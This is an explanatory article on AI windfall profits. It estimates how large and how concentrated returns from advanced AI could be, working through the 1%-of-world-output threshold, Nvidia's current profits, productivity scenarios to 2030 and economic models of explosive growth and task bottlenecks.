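# AI windfalls: estimating how large, how fast and how concentrated the returns from advanced AI could be

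## What counts as a windfall, and the figures an estimate needs

An AI windfall is a historically large profit that a company earns from advanced artificial intelligence. For anyone to earn one, AI has to make the world's economies produce much more than they otherwise would, and a few companies have to keep an unusually large share of the increase. The first can happen without the second, because when competition drives prices down, most of the benefit of a new technology goes to its buyers and the firms that sell it earn ordinary returns. Estimates of AI windfalls are hard to compare, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use "windfall" to mean different quantities.

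The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a "windfall clause", according to the entry *Windfall Clause* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagined a firm promising that its shareholders would take all profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and that humanity would get everything above it. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing to make, because any given firm was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

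O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this suggestion into a detailed pledge for AI companies in *The Windfall Clause*. They define windfall profits as extremely high annual profits before income taxes, with 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year) as an "indicative threshold". They judged it "unlikely, but not implausible" that a firm would ever reach that threshold.

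The 1% threshold is a convention, and a firm at 0.9% would raise much the same questions as a firm at 1.1%. It matters more that the threshold is a fraction of world output. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe stressed the size of profits relative to the global economy. A trillion dollars, the figure in Bostrom's example, was about 1.4% of average yearly world output between 2008 and 2017 and is about 0.8% of it in 2026, so a fixed dollar threshold gets easier to reach every year without any company becoming more dominant.

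A forum post introducing the work, *FHI Report*, instead defines a windfall as a profit that no firm could earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The two tests can give different results. An oil company might pass 1% in a year of very high prices with no AI involved, while a breakthrough might bring an AI company $600 billion a year, more than it could have earned otherwise but less than half of 1%. The numerical test is better for estimates because anyone can check it against a set of accounts.

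### Revenue, profit, rent and market value

Revenue is everything customers pay a company over some period. Profit is what remains after costs, and there are several measures of it, depending on which costs are subtracted. For example, Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips used for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about $87 billion remained after the direct costs of what it sold. Net income, which also accounts for research, administration, tax and all other items, was $65.3 billion.

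Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Very few large companies come near that, and a young company that spends more than it takes in has revenue but no profit. Fast-growing companies also often quote run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. It is a fair measure of how fast they are growing, but not of their profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues measure pre-tax income. Press reports usually give net income, which is calculated after tax, so comparisons based on those reports underestimate income by this measure.

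Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into data centres, could get 8% a year on the money elsewhere, and receive an annual profit of $100 billion. They would need $80 billion of that to keep their money in the data centres, so only the other $20 billion is rent. The 1% threshold, however, applies to the whole $100 billion. Because AI needs a great deal of capital, a firm could pass the threshold largely because its owners had invested an enormous sum, even if they earned no more on each dollar than they would have in another business.

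Market value is the price of all of a company's shares together. It is a stock, a sum that exists at one moment, whereas profit is a flow, so much per year. The two are connected, since a buyer of shares is paying today for profits in all future years. In the simplest textbook case, where profit grows at a steady rate g and investors require a return of r,

market value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g).

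With a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, a company that will earn $50 billion over the next year is worth $1 trillion. Its market value is close to 1% of a year's world output, while its profit is about 0.04%. Judging whether a windfall has arrived by market value instead of annual profit therefore overstates the company's returns by a factor of twenty.

The labour share and the capital share are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that automation could raise the capital share, either because machines' productivity grows faster than people's or because the owners of AI gain enough market power to charge more. But a higher capital share does not by itself mean a windfall for anyone in particular, because capital income also goes to landlords, bondholders and the shareholders of every other kind of company.

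### World output, and what 1% of it comes to

Gross world product is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a page in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reproduces the World Bank's data series and its definition of GDP, which is the value added by all producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. A business's value added is its sales minus the cost of what it buys from other businesses to make its products. A baker who uses $1 of flour to make a loaf that sells for $3 has added $2 of value.

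Dividing a firm's profit by world output makes much more sense than dividing its revenue by it. Profits, like wages, come out of value added, so a firm's profit is part of world output. Its revenue also includes money it paid to suppliers, who count the same dollars as revenue again, so the revenues of all the world's companies add up to far more than world output.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) latest forecasts, from October 2026, put world output for 2026 at a little over $128 trillion, including $32.64 trillion from the United States, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). One per cent of world output is therefore about $1.28 trillion, or roughly 4% of annual US output.

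| Year and source | World output | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, World Bank, as O'Keefe and colleagues used it | $85.8 trillion | $86 billion | $858 billion |
| 2025, World Bank, from FRED | $118.4 trillion | $118 billion | $1.18 trillion |
| 2026, IMF forecast of October, from Voronoi | $128 trillion | $128 billion | $1.28 trillion |
| 2031, IMF forecast of April 2026 | $158.4 trillion | $158 billion | $1.58 trillion |

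The figure for 2031 comes from the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) and is not based on anything like an AI boom. An estimate for a later year needs to be compared with world output for that year, in the same kind of dollars. The table's amounts are all in current dollars, so part of the rise is inflation.

The choice of exchange rate affects the threshold much more than the choice of forecaster. The IMF also gives world output at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries than in rich ones. On that basis, its April forecast for 2026 is $222.8 trillion instead of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, and the 1% threshold would be more than $2.2 trillion. Purchasing-power figures are the better guide to living standards, but the threshold should use market exchange rates because companies report their profits at those rates.

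### How close companies are now

O'Keefe and colleagues looked for firms near the threshold and found only one above 0.1% of world output. Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, made about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129%. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, which they put at approximately 0.06%, though their own numbers give a share closer to 0.07%. Both profits are net income after tax, so the two companies' shares would be somewhat higher under the paper's own definition. They found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

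Nvidia's annual profit is now running well above 0.1% of world output. Four quarters like the one that ended in October 2026 would bring it $261 billion in profit, about 0.20% of world output. Multiplying one quarter by four is a rough method, but Nvidia passes 0.1% without it. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and if it keeps the same fraction as profit, its profit from those two quarters alone will be nearly $139 billion, more than 0.1% of a full year's world output. For any other company, the 0.1% threshold is a profit of $128 billion a year, or $32 billion a quarter.

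Company profits are still far below the 1% line. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, has described the world's most profitable company as several hundred billion dollars short of it. At Nvidia's current pace, the shortfall is about a trillion dollars. Aramco would have had to multiply its 2018 profit by 7.7 to reach the line, while Nvidia would now have to multiply its profit by 4.9. The gap has therefore narrowed in proportion, though it has widened in dollars because world output in current dollars has grown by half.

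Nvidia, the company that has come closest, is a supplier to the companies that train and sell the most capable general models (AI developers, for short). Data-centre equipment brought in about 93% of its revenue in that quarter. AI is already producing profits on a scale that only an oil giant reached in 2018, but in this case they are going to a supplier, and an estimate of a developer's windfall has to take account of that.

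### From the gain to one firm's profit

The way to get from a claim about the economy to a claim about one company is to multiply through the steps in between:

firm's windfall = gain from AI × capture rate × developers' part of the sellers' profit × the firm's share among developers × what is left after taxes and pledges

The gain from AI is what AI's work is worth to buyers in a year minus what it costs to supply. The capture rate is the fraction of this gain that sellers keep as profit. Buyers get the rest by paying less for the work than it is worth to them. "Sellers" here means everyone on the supply side, including chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, so the third factor is the fraction of their combined profit that goes to AI developers. The fourth is one firm's share of the developers' profit. The fifth is the fraction of that share left after the firm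 has paid tax and honoured any promise to give profits away, such as a Windfall Clause.

Suppose, only to show the arithmetic, that AI brings a gain of $10 trillion a year. Sellers capture 20% of it, or $2 trillion, and developers get half of that, or $1 trillion. The leading developer has 40% of the developers' profit, or $400 billion. Taxes and pledges take a quarter of that, leaving $300 billion.

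O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall by profit before income tax, so the figure to compare with their threshold is this firm's $400 billion before the last factor is applied, or about 0.3% of 2026 output. Applying the last factor gives the amount the owners end up with.

An estimate can be wrong even when every factor is reasonable. One possible error is counting a cost twice. If the "cost to supply" in the gain already includes Nvidia's profit on the chips, subtracting the suppliers' part later removes the same money again. The cost in the first step should include only the labour, energy, materials and ordinary return on capital that go into AI, not anyone's extra profit. Another error is treating the factors as independent. A developer with no serious rivals has a large share of the developers' profit and can also charge more, so the capture rate and the firm's share tend to rise together.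 This makes a very large result more likely than it would be if the two were independent, and multiplying a middling value for each does not show that.

The most common mistake is to take a number from the wrong place in the chain, or from outside it, and call it profit. Using revenue instead of profit would put Nvidia at 0.36% of world output rather than 0.20%, and that error is relatively small because Nvidia keeps so much of its revenue as profit. The largest errors come from starting with a GDP forecast. If a reader takes a forecast that AI will add $10 trillion to world output as the AI companies' windfall, then on the round numbers above, the reader's estimate is too high by a factor of 25 for the leading firm.

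A rise in GDP also differs somewhat from the gain from AI. GDP includes the building of data centres, which is a cost when measuring the gain, and leaves out much of the benefit people get from free or very cheap services. A GDP forecast therefore needs adjusting before it can be used as the first figure in the chain.

There is a further catch, which is that the threshold moves. If AI makes the world economy larger, 1% of the world economy is larger too. Write Y for world output without AI's contribution, G for the gain, and m for the fraction of the gain that ends up as one firm's profit before tax (the second, third and fourth factors multiplied together). Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole gain shows up in measured output. The firm then has a windfall when

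m × G ≥ 1% × (Y + G), which for m above 1% means G ≥ 1% × Y ÷ (m − 1%).

In the example m is 4%. With Y at $128 trillion, the gain would have to reach about $43 trillion a year, a third of present world output, before the leading developer crossed the windfall threshold. Ignoring the threshold's movement would give a figure of $32 trillion, which is too low. At an m of 10% the required gain drops to about $14 trillion, and at 2% it rises to $128 trillion, which would double the world economy. If m is 1% or less, no gain from AI, however large, gives the firm a windfall.

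## Estimating the output AI could add by 2030

The first number in the chain is the gain from AI. Published forecasts range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Totals like these are difficult to argue about because a low one could reflect doubts about the technology or an expectation that companies will be slow to use it. Building the number up from its parts makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree.

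*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much output AI could add in the United States up to the start of 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### From one task to the whole economy

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. A task is a kind of work, such as reviewing contracts, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. People do some instances without AI and some with its help, and AI does others alone. Estimating how much AI raises productivity requires knowing which tasks it affects, what fraction of their instances people actually use it for, and how much cheaper it makes each of those instances.

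Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives the rule for adding up the savings. If something takes up 10% of all spending and its cost falls by 5%, the cost of producing everything falls by about 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. The economy can then make about 0.5% more with the same workers and equipment. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined.

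Korinek and colleagues weigh each task by its share of wages. Wages are about 60% of income in the United States, so a task with 10% of all wages takes up 6% of all spending. Adding up the savings over every task gives

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of their instances done with AI × saving on each instance.

Their worked example takes a labour share of 0.6. AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it on 40% of the instances, and the saving is 0.45:

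0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

The 0.45 is a natural logarithm, not a percentage. The cost of an instance falls to e^−0.45, or 64%, of what it was. That is a 36% cut, and it means the same money buys 57% more. The three measures of the saving (0.45, 36% and 57%) are nearly equal when savings are small, but when savings are large it matters a great deal which one goes into the formula.

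*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), for example, estimates a 20% rise in productivity over ten years by multiplying 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. But a worker who produces 2.75 times as much has cut the cost of each unit by 64%, not by 175%. Replacing 175.1% with 64% gives a rise of about 7%, and replacing it with the natural logarithm of 2.75, which is 1.01, gives about 11%. The calculation also has no factor for how much people use AI, which amounts to assuming that they will use it for everything it can do.

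Even with the right inputs, the multiplication is exact only for small savings. In Korinek and colleagues' example, it gives 3.2%, while the full solution gives 2.9%. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so production shifts only weakly towards a task when it becomes cheaper. If contract review costs a third less, companies buy somewhat more of it but spend less on it in total, so further savings on it add less to output.

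### Three scenarios for the United States

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it 10% of the times they do those tasks. That comes to 1.4% of the economy's work. The 14% is based on records of how people use Claude in their jobs. The 10% is a judgement. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but firms that use AI do so for only a few of their tasks and not every time.

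Headline adoption figures are therefore a bad substitute for this input. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 56.1% of businesses in an index run by the payments company Ramp had adopted AI tools by August 2026. Entering 56% instead of 10% in the formula would make the present gain more than five times too large.

With a saving of 0.35, the starting values give a productivity gain so far of about 0.3%, or just under $100 billion a year in the United States. Nvidia's worldwide profit is running at $261 billion a year, more than twice that. Its customers are buying chips now because they expect a much larger gain later.

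| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on each instance (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same saving as a cut in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
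| Capital stock, above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

On the path without AI, GDP grows by 2% a year. In the modest scenario it is growing by 2.4% as 2030 begins, a difference that would be hard to notice. In the substantial scenario growth is 5.4%, faster than the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario it is 15.4%, more than three times the 1999 rate.

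The scenarios differ little before 2028, but growth in the share of work done with AI offers an earlier way to tell them apart. That share would have to double about every 14 months to rise from 1.4% to the substantial scenario's 12% in three and a half years. It would have to double every nine or ten months in the extreme scenario, but only about every two years in the modest one.

Korinek and colleagues also ran their model using the public's expectations. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI for the tasks it can do, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a different kind of job. The survey did not ask for GDP forecasts. The researchers used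 the answers as inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%.

This only weakly supports the middle scenario. About 30% of respondents expect AI to save no time even on work that suits it, while 49% expect it to cut the time at least in half, so the median falls between two large groups with very different expectations. Respondents also expected more from AI in general than in their own jobs. Their answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) by 2030, but people in those occupations gave a median answer of 27% for their own working hours. The public's median inputs imply a productivity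 gain of about 4.6%, which falls to about 1.8% if 27% replaces 71%.

### Why the gain is smaller than the rise in GDP

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3% but productivity rises by only 3.1%. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, such as data centres and chips. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also distinguishes between the output an economy gains by adding equipment and the output it gains by getting more out of the workers and equipment it already has.

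Extra equipment has an annual cost. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 times a year's GDP, and each dollar of it has to bring in 11.5 cents a year: 5 cents to replace what wears out and 6.5 cents as the ordinary return to its owners. A 13.8% increase in the capital stock is worth about 48% of a year's GDP and therefore costs about 5.5% of GDP every year. Subtracting this from 8.3% leaves 2.8%. The productivity figure is slightly higher because a small rise in unemployment also lowers GDP, and this is a loss to workers but not a cost of supplying AI.

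The chain counts the gain from AI after an ordinary return on capital, so it should start with the productivity gain rather than the rise in GDP. The productivity gain is also less sensitive to assumptions about capital. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3%, but the rise falls to 6.4% if capital is harder to get and reaches 10.0% if unlimited capital is available at the ordinary return. The productivity gain stays at about 3% in all three cases because its formula has no term for the supply of capital.

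The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar point about welfare in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), where he writes that the extra investment "comes out of consumption". Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that the cost of this investment does not cancel all the gains. Cowen is right that people invest because they expect to gain more than they spend, but the productivity gain already includes whatever AI saves beyond the ordinary cost of the capital. Counting the whole rise in GDP as a welfare gain ignores the cost of the data centres.

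The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include heavy spending on equipment, while understating its wider effect on productivity. A strong GDP figure during an investment boom is therefore poor evidence of a large gain from AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version of the scenarios for general readers, puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all in 2025 prices. These figures imply GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI. In the substantial scenario, GDP is therefore $2.8 trillion a year higher with AI, but the productivity gain is only about $1.0 trillion. The productivity gain is about $0.2 trillion in the modest scenario and $4.5 trillion in the extreme one.

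A single firm could capture the entire US gain in the substantial scenario and still fall short of the $1.28 trillion windfall threshold, unless it also owned much of the new capital, whose ordinary return counts towards its profit. Sales to other countries would help, but the gain there may be smaller relative to the size of their economies. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that by 2034 AI will add 0.4 percentage points to growth in the United States, 0.3 in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

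### Why other estimates come out higher or lower

Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 and got a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. His inputs came from several studies. In one, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, rated occupational tasks, and the ratings implied that 20% of US work, measured by wages, was within AI's reach. A study of computer vision suggested that using AI would be profitable for 23% of such work. The 27% saving is the average from two experiments, in which writers with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster and customer-service staff with an AI assistant worked 14% faster.

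Acemoglu lowers the estimate to 0.53% because he expects smaller savings on tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing or advising people. With extra capital included, the corresponding rise in GDP is between 0.93% and 1.16%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula, changed the inputs, and got a gain ten times as large.

| Estimate | Tasks affected | Used on | Saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
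|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.60 | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.60 | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% over ten years |

The largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from the share of tasks AI affects, which Aghion and Bunel put three times as high. They took it from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, while Acemoglu used ratings of individual tasks. They also more than double the share of those tasks on which AI is worth using, because they assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year. Their figure for the saving is about 50% higher, mainly because they include an experiment in which programmers finished 56% faster, which Acemoglu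 had set aside as too narrow. The labour share makes almost no difference. Trying every combination of published inputs, Aghion and Bunel get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

Acemoglu's inputs for saving and cost now look too low. The experiments tested ChatGPT-3.5 and a coding assistant built on GPT-3, which are several generations behind the models of 2026. Nolan reports that the average price businesses pay for a million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for, fell by 41% between March and late summer 2026, though part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models. The low figure for use is harder to dismiss, because Ramp's economist told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that made most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive.

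Even the modest scenario, the lowest of the three, is faster than Acemoglu's estimate, the best-known sceptical forecast. The two have almost the same inputs, but in the modest scenario the economy gains the extra output by 2030 instead of over ten years.

The large estimates from banks and consultancies need more care because they usually measure something other than productivity gains. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a Goldman Sachs report, estimated that AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7%. According to The National's *AI may affect 300 million jobs but will boost global economy* (2023), this refers to the ten years after at least half of the world's companies have started using AI, so the forecast has no fixed date. McKinsey's figure, which Acemoglu quotes, is 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of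 extra GDP growth a year in advanced economies, but it covers AI and other automation together. Both are GDP forecasts that include the output of extra capital, so comparing them with a productivity gain requires subtracting the cost of that capital.

Goldman's forecast of 0.4 percentage points for the United States is much more cautious, even though its economists think AI could ultimately automate about a quarter of work in advanced economies. The National (2023) gives two of their reasons. Companies may be slow to adopt AI, and AI may be the "next wave" of innovation, in which case some of its contribution would only replace what earlier waves contributed.

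Korinek and colleagues also list the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, among the forecasters whose numbers resemble the substantial scenario. But the group's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, which is much lower than the substantial scenario and closer to the modest one.

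### What the scenarios leave out

The model estimates what the economy could produce, on the assumption that all of it will be bought. But people who lose their jobs spend less, and the businesses they bought from may then cut jobs too. This would hardly matter in the modest scenario, but in the extreme one unemployment reaches 11.9%, and a fall in spending could reduce GDP substantially. Lower spending would also reduce the gain from AI, because companies with fewer orders have less work to give it.

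A financial crisis would also lower the result. Korinek and colleagues' test with scarce capital gives a rough idea of how much. In the extreme scenario, the rise in GDP falls from 32.4% to 21.3%. But the test holds the use of AI fixed. If a crash stopped data centres from being built, people would also use AI less, and the productivity gain would shrink along with GDP. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions another omission, local opposition to data centres, which would have much the same effect.

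Leaving out robotics makes the estimates too low. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which account for about 62% of employment. If robots let AI affect another 10% of the economy's tasks, the productivity gain would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, assuming the substantial scenario's values for use and saving. Robots could also remove bottlenecks. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links", the tasks machines cannot do, hold back growth however good machines become at everything else. But factories would have to build and install the robots first, so the effect by 2030 is probably small. The model also omits some of the feedback from automated research, which would raise the estimates.

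The assumption that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI is uncertain too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that 150 years of remarkable inventions may have been needed just to keep US growth at 2%. If so, growth without AI might be below 2%. In that case, subtracting 2% from actual growth would understate AI's contribution.

Anthropic, which published the scenarios, sells AI and benefits when customers and investors expect a lot from it, and the estimate of the share of tasks affected today comes from its own data. Still, the inputs do not look inflated. The saving estimated from conversations with Claude was 1.6 in logarithms, but Korinek and colleagues started from values of 0.30 to 0.45, in line with field trials. Using 1.6 in the substantial scenario would have given a productivity gain of more than 11%. Acemoglu and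 other outside economists commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

The scenarios have no probabilities, which is the most inconvenient omission for anyone estimating a windfall. The substantial scenario is the middle one, but it is not necessarily the most likely. A bet gives a rough outside estimate of the probability of something like the extreme scenario. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), in August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds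 the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The bet is weak evidence because it involves only five people, and it runs to 2033 rather than 2030.

Even so, the average depends heavily on the weights. With 20% on the extreme scenario and 40% on each of the other two, the average productivity gain is 4.2%, well above the substantial scenario's 3.1%. Nearly two thirds of that average comes from the extreme scenario.

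## Testing whether growth could become explosive

In the extreme scenario, US output is growing by more than 15% a year at the start of 2030, when the estimates stop. An estimate for any later date needs an assumption about whether the growth rate falls, stays steady or keeps rising. Growth is explosive when the growth rate keeps increasing, and economists often use 30% annual growth in world output as a practical marker. At a constant 30%, world output would grow from $128 trillion to more than $1,700 trillion in ten years.

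### The two feedback loops

In the first loop, output buys machines that do the work of people. Today this soon reaches a limit, because a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output. The limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose $1 million of such machines produces $500,000 of output a year, their owners spend 40% of that output on new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The owners then add $200,000 of machines and lose $50,000 in the first year, so the stock of machines grows by 15%, and output grows with it. That is extremely fast, but the growth rate stays at 15% a year unless the machines also get better.

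In the second loop, AI does the research that improves AI, and the better AI then does more research. Growth can keep rising this way only if each improvement speeds up research more than using up the easy discoveries slows it down. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would make growth rise sooner but might not be enough to cause the rise alone.

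### The idea-production equation

Economists describe research with an idea-production equation. The version that Korinek and colleagues use can be written as

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β.

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people. R is research input, meaning staff, equipment and computing. λ describes how much extra research helps. When λ is 1, doubling R doubles how fast A grows, and when it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted. β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, and ν is a constant.

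Growth stays steady when R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, which means that

growth of ideas = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research input.

Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and β at 2.86, based on earlier studies of research productivity, so λ ÷ β is about 0.35. In their scenario without AI, US research spending grows by 4.8% a year and the stock of ideas grows by about 1.7%. With these values, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about seven times as much research.

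So far, research input has come from outside the equation. A feedback loop makes it depend on the ideas themselves. If each 1% rise in the stock of ideas increases research input by k%, then R is proportional to A^k, and the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(λk − β). There are three cases:

- If λk is less than β, growth slows as ideas accumulate, unless research also gets more resources from outside the loop.
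- If λk equals β, growth is steady.
- If λk is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas at a finite date.

Growth therefore explodes when λk ÷ β is above 1. The equation then produces an infinite value, which economists call a singularity. Energy or materials would run short before that happened, so the equation no longer describes anything real at that point.

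For AI software, k is 1, because an improvement that halves the computing power an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The test is therefore whether λ ÷ β is above 1, and the economy-wide value of 0.35 would be far too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this test to research on a fixed stock of chips. It concludes that the returns to software research could be high enough for explosive growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

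The evidence also comes from research teams of human size. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if the work divides into useful parts that people or machines can work on at the same time. Standard models assume that it always does, however many AI researchers there are. If that assumption fails, λ falls as the number of researchers grows, and past data make an explosion look more likely than it is. The argument concerns timing more than outcome, because its author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

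### Three models of explosive growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model both production and research as collections of tasks that machines take over at a pace the model takes as given. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both. If people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks may hold back everything else. The chapter describes which outcomes are possible under which conditions and gives no date for an explosion.

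*GATE* (2025), a model by Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, traces investment through both loops. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The chips and research together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more "digital workers" on each. This raises output, part of which is then reinvested.

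GATE has no single forecast, because growth depends on settings the user chooses, such as how much effective compute full automation would take. Some of its assumptions favour fast growth. A benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows in advance how they will turn out. Real investors lack this foresight, and an optional setting that adds uncertainty could slow investment. But the model does include the cost of expanding quickly and limits on energy. Leaving out productivity growth unrelated to AI makes its results somewhat too low.

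*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, could help engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

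The six years are counted from full automation of software research, so they don't indicate when that automation will happen. AI researchers are less confident about what would follow. In a survey that the Google DeepMind paper cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines becoming able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### The bottleneck argument

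Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a much slower acceleration. They assume that tasks are poor replacements for one another, so the scarcest ones limit output. For example, a builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs someone to lay the bricks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

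Take an economy with 100 equally costly tasks, in which AI makes 90 free and leaves the other 10 as they are. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for what happens to output, in which s is the share of spending that went to the tasks that became free and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

When s is 0.9, the part in the first brackets is 10. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes the exponent 0.43, and 10^0.43 is about 2.7. Output therefore less than triples, even though 90% of the work now costs nothing. Output would also rise about 2.7-fold if the 90 tasks were only nearly free, producing 100 times as much from the same resources.

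| Tasks that become free | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, 33% of spending | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of spending | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 90%, and every freed worker moves to the other tasks | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

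In the last row, the formula leaves everyone who worked on the 90 tasks idle. If they all moved to the other 10 tasks, had the equipment they needed and worked as well as the people already there, those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and output would rise 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Over ten years, a 2.7-fold rise is growth of about 10% a year, while a 27-fold rise is 39% a year, well past the usual marker for explosive growth. The real figure would probably be in between, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. So forecasters can reject explosive growth by assuming either that tasks are hard to substitute or that people are slow to change jobs, and the second assumption is easy to miss.

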